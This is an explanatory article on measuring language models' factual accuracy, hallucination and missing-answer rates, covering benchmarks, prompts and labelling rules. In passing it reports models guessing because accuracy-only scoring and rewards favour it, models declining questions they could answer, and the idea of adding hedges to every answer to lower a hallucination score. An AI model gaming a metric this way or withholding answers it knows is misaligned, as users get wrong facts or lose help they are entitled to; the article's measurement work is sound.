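# Measuring hallucination and missing-answer rates in language model outputs from human labels

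## The three labels and the three rates

Researchers call a large language model's answer a hallucination when it sounds plausible but is false. To measure how often a model hallucinates, people commonly ask it a fixed list of factual questions and label each answer correct, incorrect or unsure. Factual accuracy is the share of all answers labelled correct, the hallucination rate is the share labelled incorrect, and the missing rate is the share labelled unsure, which includes replies such as "I don't know".

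Most well-known tests of language models report only accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards (public rankings of models). Only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. An accuracy score gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", though the difference matters a lot to the person asking. Someone who learns that the model doesn't know can look the answer up elsewhere, while someone who gets a wrong date has no particular reason to check it.

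Scoring by accuracy alone also favours guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a person's birthday when it has no information about the date. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but if it declines to answer, it scores zero. More generally, a guess with probability q of being right adds q points on average and a declined answer adds none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever q is above zero. The same incentive appears in training. In an experiment in *TruthRL* (2025), the reward distinguished only correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy rose strongly, and the model moved towards never declining.

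Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. The accuracy of o4-mini was therefore 4.6 percentage points higher, but its error rate was 56 points higher. Most people choosing a model for factual questions would want to know both differences.

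### Definitions and a worked example

Let N be the total number of answers, and let C, I and U be the numbers of answers labelled correct, incorrect and unsure. Then:

- factual accuracy = C/N
- hallucination rate = I/N
- missing rate = U/N

Each answer gets exactly one label, so C + I + U = N. Dividing both sides by N gives

C/N + I/N + U/N = 1,

which means that the three rates always sum to 100%, apart from rounding. Any two of them therefore fix the third.

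Take an invented example. A model answers 200 questions, and the people checking it label 120 answers correct, 50 incorrect and 30 unsure. Its factual accuracy is 120/200 = 60%, its hallucination rate is 50/200 = 25% and its missing rate is 30/200 = 15%. (Of the 30 unsure labels, 18 mark questions that the model declined to answer, and 12 mark answers that the checker could not judge right or wrong.)

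Suppose another model also answers 120 questions correctly but answers the other 80 incorrectly. Its accuracy is still 60%, and its hallucination rate is 40%. A third model might answer 120 correctly and decline the other 80, which would give it the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of zero. An accuracy of 60% is therefore compatible with any hallucination rate from zero to 40%.

Because the three rates sum to 100%, a reader can often calculate one that a publication leaves out. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure on a set of difficult questions written by people, so the remaining 27.0% must be incorrect.

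The subtraction works only if all the rates share the denominator N, and some publications use a different one. *FactNet* (2026), for instance, calculates its hallucination rate over only the questions that the model did not refuse. The names of the rates also vary. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) uses "miss rate" for the share of answers that are either hallucinated or declined. By that definition, the 200-answer example has a miss rate of 40%, although its missing rate is 15%.

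An annotator is a person who labels a model's answers by comparing them with reference answers, which are the answers a study takes as true. Many studies give this job to another language model, called a model judge, because it is faster and cheaper. The SimpleQA figures above came from a model judge, GPT-4.1. The formulas are the same for human and model labels, but the counts may differ.

### Head-to-Tail

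*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets out accuracy, hallucination rate and missing rate together in this form. The team at Meta Reality Labs wanted to know how much factual knowledge language models hold and whether they might replace knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things (for example, an "author" link between a book and a person).

The 18,171 questions come from existing databases. About half come from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, and the rest cover films, books and academic research. Each question follows one of 423 templates and asks for one attribute of a person or thing, with the reference answer taken from the database. One question asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The reference answer was Stuart Woods. GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, a believable hallucination because he wrote a different novel with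 the same title.

The benchmark's name refers to popularity. Sun and colleagues ranked the people and things in each database by a measure such as votes for a film or citations for an article. They added up the popularity scores from the top of the list and divided the list where the running total reached one third and two thirds of the whole. The top group is the head, the middle group is the torso, and the bottom group is the tail.

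The paper's small illustration has twelve items, with scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s. The total is 24, so each group must hold 8 points, which puts one item in the head, three in the torso and eight in the tail. Real data are far more lopsided. Among film and television titles, the head had 767 and the tail more than 7.5 million. Each template supplied equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail, so obscure facts strongly affect the results.

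The hallucination rate included both wholly and partly wrong answers, so a reply that mixed a right detail with a wrong one counted in full as a hallucination. The missing rate counted empty replies and replies of "unsure", which the instructions told the models to give when they did not know the answer. "Unsure" was the model's own reply in Head-to-Tail, but in other studies it is the annotator's verdict. For example, in *How to Evaluate an LLM, Part 2*, Weights & Biases had people check 132 answers from its documentation assistant, and the annotators were not sure whether 12 of them were correct.

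Most of the labels in Head-to-Tail came from a model judge. The researchers first counted "unsure" and empty replies to get the missing rate. ChatGPT then compared the other answers with the reference answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. In the examples it was given, "W Shakespeare" was correct for William Shakespeare, but "Roma Shakespeare", a blend of two names on the reference list, was incorrect. The hallucination rate was 100% minus accuracy and the missing rate. To test the judge, the researchers checked 840 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with it on 98%.

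Under a stricter rule, which required an answer to match the reference answer exactly, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 30.9% to 23.3% and its hallucination rate rose from 19.7% to 27.2%. Missing answers were counted separately, so the missing rate did not change, and every answer that no longer counted as correct became a hallucination. GPT-4's replies were the same under both rules, so the hallucination rate depends on the labelling rule as well as on the model, and a rule that is too literal inflates it.

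### What the split showed

Sun and colleagues tested 16 models. All of them are long out of date, and their scores matter now mainly for what they reveal about the three rates. Seven of the models, with results over the whole question set, are enough to show the range:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% |
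| LLaMA-33B | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 14.4% | 84.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 9.2% | 62.6% | 28.2% |
| Flan-T5 (3B) | 2.3% | 17.4% | 80.3% |

GPT-4 had the best accuracy, at 30.9%, and LLaMA-33B, a model from Meta, reached 18.2%. Accuracy does not show how differently the two models behaved when they did not give a correct answer. GPT-4 usually declined to answer, while LLaMA-33B almost never did, and four out of five of its replies were wrong. LLaMA-33B and ChatGPT were only about two points apart in accuracy, but LLaMA-33B hallucinated more than five times as often. On the questions about academic research, GPT-4 got 10.0% right and LLaMA-33B 7.1%, with hallucination rates of 6.8% and 90.3%.

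The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. Flan-T5 (3B), a small model, hallucinated less often than GPT-4 because it declined four in five questions, and it got only 2.3% of the questions right. A useless program that replied "unsure" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero.

Vicuna-13B is a version of LLaMA-13B with further training in following instructions. Its accuracy was 5.2 points lower than LLaMA-13B's, but its hallucination rate was also 21.7 points lower, because it replied "unsure" far more often. It still gave wrong answers to well over half the questions. Sun and colleagues attribute the change to the extra training, which they say made the model more conservative about giving factual answers. Whether the drop in hallucinations was worth the loss of accuracy depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the rates don't measure.

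Separating hallucinated from missing answers also shows a difference between models on obscure facts that accuracy alone would not. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% on head (popular) questions to 19.0% on tail (obscure) questions, and Llama 2's fell from 16.2% to 6.1%. But GPT-4's hallucination rate also fell, from 23.3% to 15.9%, while Llama 2's rose from 30.3% to 38.6%. GPT-4 declined to answer far more often on the tail (65.1% of questions, against 36.3% on the head), while Llama 2's rate hardly changed, going from 53.5% to 55.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's assessment of its own confidence plays a role, because a model that can tell when it lacks a fact will decline more often as facts get more obscure. The rates alone don't test this hypothesis.

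Later studies kept the three rates. *KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on a random sample of 1,125 questions from the DBpedia part of Head-to-Tail, with 375 each from head, torso and tail. GPT-4o answered 50.2% correctly, hallucinated on 16.0% and gave no answer to 33.8%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for 2023, because the sample was smaller and a different model judged the answers.

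When GPT-4o could look facts up in DBpedia, its accuracy rose to 79.9% and its hallucination rate dropped to 3.5%. These figures are weak evidence of what the model had memorised, because DBpedia was also the source of the reference answers. The same study compared two systems built to search such databases, StructGPT and the team's own KERAG. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 89.5% and 90.8%, but StructGPT hallucinated about twice as often. StructGPT hallucinated on 10.5% of the questions and never declined to answer, while KERAG hallucinated on 4.9% and declined 4.3%.

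Developers still face a tradeoff between missing answers and incorrect ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. A test that reported only accuracy would have shown the improvement without the increase in incorrect answers.

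## Choosing the questions and telling the model when to decline

Before anyone labels an answer, the people running a test choose a set of questions and an instruction for the model. Both choices affect all three rates, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### The instruction

In the Head-to-Tail prompt (the text sent to the model with each question), Sun and colleagues allowed the reply "unsure", asked for brief answers, and included two examples: an easy question with its answer, and an unanswerable question with the reply "unsure". When they removed the "unsure" option and checked 150 randomly chosen questions by hand, ChatGPT guessed more often and its hallucination rate was 13 percentage points higher.

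The rates also changed when Sun and colleagues replaced the easy example with a question built from the same template as the one being asked, so that a question about a book's author followed another of the same kind. ChatGPT's missing rate fell by about 16 points on both popular and obscure facts. On popular facts, accuracy rose by 8.9 points and the hallucination rate by 7.5. On obscure facts, accuracy rose by 5.9 points and the hallucination rate by 9.7. The researchers suspect that the familiar example made ChatGPT more confident, so it answered questions it would otherwise have declined.

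Newer models can react even more strongly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested three models on PopQA, a set of questions that leans towards obscure facts. They first asked the bare questions, then told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. They report how many questions each model answered and what share of those answers was wrong, and multiplying these figures gives the three rates (rounded here to whole percentages):

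| Model | Prompt | Factual accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Bare question | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bare question | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bare question | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

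The three models' ranking by hallucination rate reverses completely between the two prompts. Llama 3 8B goes from worst to best because it declined nearly every question, which makes it useless.

GPT-5 mini also declined many questions that it could have answered. Zong and colleagues made it give a best guess on the questions it had declined, and the correct guesses made up 53% of all its correct answers. Its missing rate of 71% therefore greatly overstates how much it didn't know.

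Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer can have little effect. In one test, Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 point for a correct answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0.4 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is q, answering scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which beats 0.4 only when q is above 70%. With a penalty of 100 points, q would have to be above 99.4%. Yet GPT-5 mini got 41.8% of the questions it answered wrong when the stated penalty was 1, and 42.5% when it was 100. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. Researchers have to measure the effect of an instruction because it is hard to predict from the instruction's logic.

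### Two opposite instructions in current use

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, encourages them to decline in its AA-Omniscience test, which covers subjects such as law, health and software. The company instructs the model to give just the answer, but to be clear if it does not know or needs more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt.

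The research group Epoch AI instead asks models to guess. It uses SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues selected from SimpleQA (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, each question now comes with the statement "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch AI also tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess.

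Epoch AI adopted this wording on August 27, 2026, after testing 12 models with nine instructions and with the question alone. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the new instruction cut declined answers from an average of 15% to under 1%.

Each instruction suits what the organisation measures. Epoch AI reports only the share of questions answered correctly, and a model that declines 82% of them cannot score above 18%, even if it could have answered them all correctly. Artificial Analysis also tests whether a model declines when it can't answer correctly, which requires giving it a reason to decline. The two sets of results can't be compared as hallucination rates. Under Epoch AI's prompt, almost every response that isn't correct is a wrong answer rather than a declined question,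 so the hallucination rate would be close to 100% minus accuracy and would add almost no information.

A missing rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt. Leaving out instructions about declining doesn't solve the problem, as the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. The missing rate then depends on the tendency to guess or decline that the model picked up in training.

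A better option is to run the test twice. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses one prompt that asks only for an answer and another that also allows "I don't know". The first run gives a better estimate of what the model knows. Comparing the two runs shows how many wrong answers the model avoids, and how many correct ones it loses, when it may decline.

### Difficulty, popularity and changing answers

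Test builders often look for questions that existing models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. Haas and colleagues started with SimpleQA and removed near-duplicates, including many of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When several questions came from the same source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

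In the last step, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that all three models had answered correctly, leaving 1,000. This lowered the score of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58.4% to 55.6%. The score is F1, which is almost the same as accuracy for a model that rarely declines. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would fall by about this much if it had also answered nearly all of the 73 correctly, since 58.4% of 1,073 is about 627, and subtracting 73 leaves 554 out of 1,000, or 55.4%.

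Selecting questions this way can also put particular models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The questions were chosen partly based on GPT-4o's mistakes, which probably explains some of its drop, although the set changed in other ways too. A hallucination rate of 40% on questions picked for difficulty doesn't mean that 40% of a model's everyday answers are wrong.

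As models improve, a difficult test becomes easy and its makers have to choose new questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed saturated questions, which models now answer too easily for them to be informative, and added new ones. Most models scored lower, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page attributes to the change of questions and not to the models getting worse. Someone comparing a model's September and November scores could easily report, wrongly, that the model had declined.

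The popularity of the facts also matters, and it can raise one model's measured hallucination rate while lowering another's. Head-to-Tail draws equally on head, torso and tail entries, ordered from most to least popular, but the tail contains at least 82% of the entries in each of its databases. A random draw would therefore have produced mostly tail questions. This would have lowered GPT-4's hallucination rate and raised Llama 2's, because GPT-4 hallucinated less on tail questions than it did overall, while Llama 2 hallucinated more.

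Some questions also have answers that change. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions for testing systems that search for information before they answer. Of these questions, 10% have answers that can change within seconds (such as a share price), 13% from day to day and 23% over a year or more. Annotators who check a response against an old reference answer may mark an up-to-date response as incorrect. Yang and colleagues therefore saved web pages and database records when they posed the questions, so that later tests could use the same snapshot. Sun and colleagues left changeable facts out of Head-to-Tail.

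### Questions that have no answer

Declining is the right response to some questions, but when a question rests on a false premise, the best response is to correct it. False-premise questions make up 12% of CRAG. One asks for the name of the rap album Taylor Swift released before moving to pop. There is no such album, so a model that gives a title is hallucinating, and one that points out the mistake is correct. A plain "I don't know" misleads nobody, but CRAG counts it as a missing answer.

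To score such questions, researchers need to decide in advance what the model should do. In *AbstentionBench*, from the public AI test collection Inspect Evals, each question has a label for whether the model should decline, and a model judge decides whether it did. Researchers can then distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones, which they can't do with a single missing-answer rate.

Some studies count a justified refusal as a correct answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) does so, and defines hallucination as answering a question that the model should have declined. In one of its tests, the model should decline all 100 questions. A model that declined 90 of them would have an accuracy of 90%, a missing rate of 90% and a hallucination rate of 10%. These rates add up to 190% instead of 100% because each refusal counts as both correct and missing.

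A model that declined everything would also get a perfect score on that test, so researchers need to include answerable questions. In the same paper's main test, an instruction to decline when appropriate reduced the hallucination rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to zero, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

In the 200-answer example, accuracy and the missing rate would depend heavily on how refusals to unanswerable questions are counted. The model had 120 correct, 50 incorrect and 30 unsure labels. Suppose the testers add 50 unanswerable questions, and the model declines 40 and invents answers to 10. The hallucination rate is then 60/250 = 24%. Counting the 40 refusals as unsure gives an accuracy of 120/250 = 48% and a missing rate of 70/250 = 28%, while counting them as correct gives an accuracy of 160/250 = 64% and a missing rate of 30/250 = 12%.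 It is clearest to report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

### How much each kind of question counts

Even when the questions and answers stay the same, the rates depend on how much weight each kind of question gets. Suppose the original 200 questions consist of 100 easy and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions the model has 80 correct, 10 incorrect and 10 unsure labels. On the hard questions it has 40, 40 and 20. Its hallucination rate is therefore 10% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If w is the share of hard questions, the overall rate is

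(1 − w) × 10% + w × 40%.

With equal numbers of each, this gives the 25% from before. Other mixes give different results:

| Share of hard questions | Factual accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 80% | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Someone who mostly asks easy questions would see about half as many hallucinations as someone who mostly asks hard ones.

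CRAG shows the same effect with real products. Yang and colleagues put its questions to five systems that search for information, and people graded the answers. The researchers calculated hallucination rates from the same answers in two ways, first counting every question equally and then weighting each type of question by how often it comes up in real use. Perplexity.ai's rate fell from 25.3% with equal weights to 20.9% with traffic weights, while ChatGPT Plus's rose slightly from 25.0% to 25.7%. The change in weighting therefore moved Perplexity.ai from marginally worse than ChatGPT Plus to clearly better.

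Traffic weights are better for estimating what users will experience, but they are only as accurate as the information about what users ask. Yang and colleagues weighted all five subject areas equally even in the traffic-weighted figures, because the mix of subjects varied so much between uses. A company that wants to know how often its own customers will get wrong answers would have to use its own mix of questions.

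### What to fix and publish

Researchers should use the same prompt and sampling settings for every model and publish both, including the prompt's exact wording and any examples in it. Sampling settings control how the model picks its words. One of them is temperature, which makes the choice of words more random as it increases. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and to 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value.

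Repeating some of the questions shows how stable the answers are. When Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT roughly 1,200 questions a second time, 18% of the answers changed. Asking for brief answers reduced this to 4%, and adding the "unsure" option with examples reduced it to 1%. An evaluation also needs a rule for technical failures. CRAG counts an empty reply or a system error as a missing answer, so an unreliable connection could raise the missing rate. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times.

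A report should also say which tools the model could use. Haas and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified with tools such as web search, so readers need to know whether search was available to interpret a rate from that test.

Readers need to know where the questions came from, which models the testers used to filter them and what weights the testers applied. If the testers also publish the rates for each group of questions, readers can apply their own weights. Publishing every question is riskier because developers may then train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis releases some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the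 public ones are a fair sample.

A published rate should come with the test date and the version of the questions. Epoch AI withdrew its earlier SimpleQA Verified scores when it changed the prompt, but old figures can keep circulating under the same test name.

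## Writing the rules for correct, incorrect and unsure

An "unsure" label can mean either that the model declined to answer or that the annotator could not judge its answer right or wrong. Only a declined answer counts as missing, and it provides information about the model. When the annotator cannot judge an answer, the label mostly reflects the available evidence, since an annotator with a better source might have been able to judge it.

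In the 200-answer example, the missing rate of 15% includes 18 declined answers and 12 undecided ones. If only declined answers count as missing, the rate is 18/200 = 9%. A reader who sees 15% will think the model declines much more often than it does. The 12 undecided answers could turn out to be right or wrong, so the accuracy and the hallucination rate are uncertain too.

### Two questions in sequence

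The simplest fix is to ask annotators two questions in order: did the response give an answer, and if so, is the answer right? This produces four outcomes instead of three:

| Did the response give an answer? | Is the answer right? | Outcome | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (not asked) | Declined | 18 |
| Yes | Yes | Correct | 120 |
| Yes | No | Incorrect | 50 |
| Yes | Cannot tell | Undecided | 12 |

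Annotators can usually tell whether a response contains an answer by reading it, without a reference answer or any research. Checking this first also prevents the common mistake of marking "I don't know" incorrect because it doesn't match the reference answer.

Some studies have already separated the system's "unsure" from the annotator's. In *DelucionQA* (2023), annotators recorded separately whether the system said it was unable to answer. *VeriTrail* (2025) gave annotators an "Uncertain" column next to the label column, so they could choose a label and still record their doubt. Its labels also distinguished conflicting evidence, insufficient evidence and claims that the annotator did not understand. These problems need different remedies. More searching may help when evidence is insufficient, but if good sources conflict, researchers may have to remove the question.

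The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) could also label a claim as not having enough information. If one annotator chose this label and another found evidence for or against the claim, the judgement with evidence took precedence. This rule is sensible because one annotator's failure to find evidence doesn't count against the evidence another found.

If the form has no "unsure" option, annotators have to record their doubts under another label. In a human check for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators had to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, and the researchers counted "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported. They counted it this way to match the automatic checkers they were testing, which also treated such claims as unsupported. But readers who see only the totals can't separate the annotators' doubts from their negative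 verdicts.

### Three sets of published rules

CRAG, SimpleQA and HalluScore have detailed labelling rules, and they differ most on responses that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong.

For CRAG, Yang and colleagues used four labels:

- A *perfect* answer is correct and contains nothing made up.
- An *acceptable* answer is useful but incomplete, or has a minor error.
- A *missing* answer is a reply such as "I don't know", a system error or a request to clarify the question.
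- An *incorrect* answer gives wrong or irrelevant information.

In practice, "incorrect" also covered unintelligible answers, serious formatting errors and answers about a very different place or period from the one in the question. For automatic grading, the researchers merged "perfect" and "acceptable", leaving the usual three labels. "Missing" always describes the system's response, not the grader's doubt.

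*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the grading rules for SimpleQA. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges with a phrase such as "I think". It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the whole reference answer nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues wrote these rules for a model judge, but people can apply them too.

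In the worked examples, the question is what Barack Obama's children are named, and the correct answer is Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits not knowing the other name is not attempted. A response that doesn't know the names but adds that Obama has three children is incorrect, because he has two. A false side remark can therefore make a refusal incorrect. Annotators using the two-question form would probably mark this response as declined, so the instructions need to cover this case explicitly.

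For HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label the answers of 17 models as hallucinated or not. The paper defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim about the world that the model presents as fact, and calls any other incorrect output an error. So "I don't know" and a wrong answer with clear signs of doubt are errors but not hallucinations. Phrases such as "many people believe" don't count as doubt, and annotators labelled answers containing them as hallucinations. If the main answer was right but included a false detail, annotators chose "no hallucination" and marked the false words separately.

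"No hallucination" covers correct answers, refusals and hedged wrong answers, so accuracy can't be calculated from these labels. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucinations, at about 25%, but it may have answered fewer than 75% of the questions correctly.

### Five responses, three sets of labels

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The table applies each set of rules to five invented responses. (The novel first came out in 1818.)

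| Response | CRAG | SimpleQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane Austen." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was Jane Austen." | Incorrect | Incorrect | No hallucination (an error) |
| "Mary Shelley, who first published it in 1850." | Acceptable | Correct | No hallucination (false date marked) |
| "I don't know." | Missing | Not attempted | No hallucination (an error) |
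| "An English novelist wrote it." | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | No hallucination |

Some of these labels require judgement. CRAG's instructions give a wrong date as an example of a major hallucination, which would make an answer incorrect. But they allow small errors in additional details, and the user here asked only for the author. If the question had also asked for the year, the same response would be incorrect. Under SimpleQA's rules, the response is correct because the reference answer contains no date, so "1850" doesn't contradict it.

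The vague remark is harder to label under CRAG's rules. It is true but doesn't serve the purpose of the question, so it is hardly acceptable, and it is neither a refusal nor a request for clarification. That leaves "incorrect", because the information is irrelevant, though another annotator could reasonably disagree.

If these five responses were a whole test, 60% would be incorrect under CRAG's rules and 40% under SimpleQA's, and 20% would be hallucinations under HalluScore's. The missing rate would be 20% under CRAG's rules and 40% under SimpleQA's, and it can't be calculated from HalluScore's two labels.

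Small revisions to the rules can change a response's label. When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they changed the label for responses that list several possible answers without choosing one from incorrect to not attempted. They also replaced a general instruction about rounding with a stated range for each numerical answer. For a question about the number of UN volunteers in 2019, the reference answer was 8,282 and a model answered 8,333. That response was incorrect under the old rule but correct under the new one, which accepts 8,199 to 8,365. The ranges depend on the kind of number. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, while very large quantities can be off by about 5%.

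To find ambiguous cases, Haas and colleagues had a model judge grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some claimed that the information did not exist. One model, asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, replied that the show never gives an exact number, but the reference answer was seven. An annotator could treat this reply as a refusal or as a false claim about the show. Haas and colleagues added examples to their instructions so that judges would consistently grade such replies as not attempted. Human annotators can look for their own ambiguous cases by having several people label the same small trial batch before the main labeling begins.

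### Errors that are not hallucinations

"Incorrect" is a wider category than "hallucinated", because a model can fail without making anything up. It might misread the question about *Frankenstein* and name James Whale, who directed the 1931 film, or rely on an outdated source and name a company's previous chief executive. It might also give the right answer in a language the user can't read, which a CRAG grader could mark incorrect because it is unintelligible. If annotators have only one label for all these failures, they all count towards the hallucination rate I/N, which is strictly an error rate that includes hallucinations.

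Researchers disagree on how to classify answers that misread the question. Alansari and Luqman call them "faithfulness hallucinations" and count them separately from factual ones. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in answers about scholarly papers, lists misinterpretation under incorrect answers and has a separate category for hallucinations.

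In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the researchers reviewed 606 instances that a verifier had flagged as possible hallucinations and found that 284 (47%) were real. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and 87 came from differences between sources or versions. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the total.

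Most of the confirmed hallucinations were distortions rather than inventions. Among 59 confirmed entries, 42% had a wrong numerical threshold, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% had a fabricated attribution. A wrong threshold can be dangerous in medicine, but these labels don't record how severe each mistake is.

#### Hedged answers

The disagreement between SimpleQA and HalluScore over hedged answers is part of a wider one about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only a confident incorrect answer should count, because a hedge warns the reader. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When they surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty,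 but only four said their own work had done so.

There is also a good argument for counting hedged wrong answers as hallucinations. If a hedge is enough to avoid the label, a model can lower its hallucination rate by adding "I think" to every answer, and users will still come away with wrong names and dates. How well a hedge protects users depends on whether they heed it, which the label doesn't measure.

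Annotators can mark a hedged wrong answer as incorrect and record the hedge in a separate column. Suppose 10 of the 50 incorrect answers in the 200-answer example are hedged. Then 25% of all answers are incorrect (50/200), and 20% are incorrect and unhedged (40/200). The testers can publish both figures.

#### Right answers with false details

False details also deserve a separate column, because published rules for labelling them conflict. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The competition used HalluScore and a second dataset, HalluTruthQA, whose annotators judged the whole response and counted a right answer with a wrong date as a hallucination. HalluScore's annotators would have labelled the same response "no hallucination". Two of the competition's tasks combined data from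 both, so the systems could be trained on opposite labels for the same kind of response.

### Unsupported and false claims

Reference answers are usually short, and models often add details that the reference answer doesn't mention. If the reference answer is "Mary Shelley" and the model replies "Mary Shelley, who was born in London", the birthplace is true but isn't in the reference answer. An annotator who accepts only what appears in the reference answer will mark this correct response as incorrect.

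Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules that researchers often confuse:

- **Faithfulness to the reference:** an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support.
- **Factual correctness:** an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that contradicts the reference answer, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

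Under both rules, a bare correct answer passes, and a wrong answer or a right answer with a false detail fails. The rules differ when a right answer comes with a true detail that is missing from the reference answer. For a question about the capital of France, Valjakka and colleagues write that "Paris, the capital of France" is fine under the factual rule but "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination. The factual rule is stricter about false details than SimpleQA or HalluScore. To apply it, their annotators checked the reference answer first, then searched Wikipedia and the web for anything it could not settle.

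The choice of rule had a large effect. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers, with three small models each answering the same 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled them all under the factual rule. GPT-5.4 then labelled the same answers under each rule. The paper reports how far its hallucination rates were from the human ones, which gives these figures:

| Model that answered | Human annotator, factual rule | GPT-5.4, factual rule | GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule |
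|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 47.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 37.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 99.0% |

Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 labelled almost every answer from Mistral-7B as a hallucination, although the human annotator found nothing false in about half of them. The rule affected other judges' labels less. Claude Opus 4.7's rates stayed within seven percentage points of the human rates under both rules, so the same instruction can produce different labels from different judges.

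Extra details seem to explain much of the gap. In a separate test, Valjakka and colleagues removed these details from answers and had the shortened answers judged again under the faithfulness rule. The share of acceptable answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

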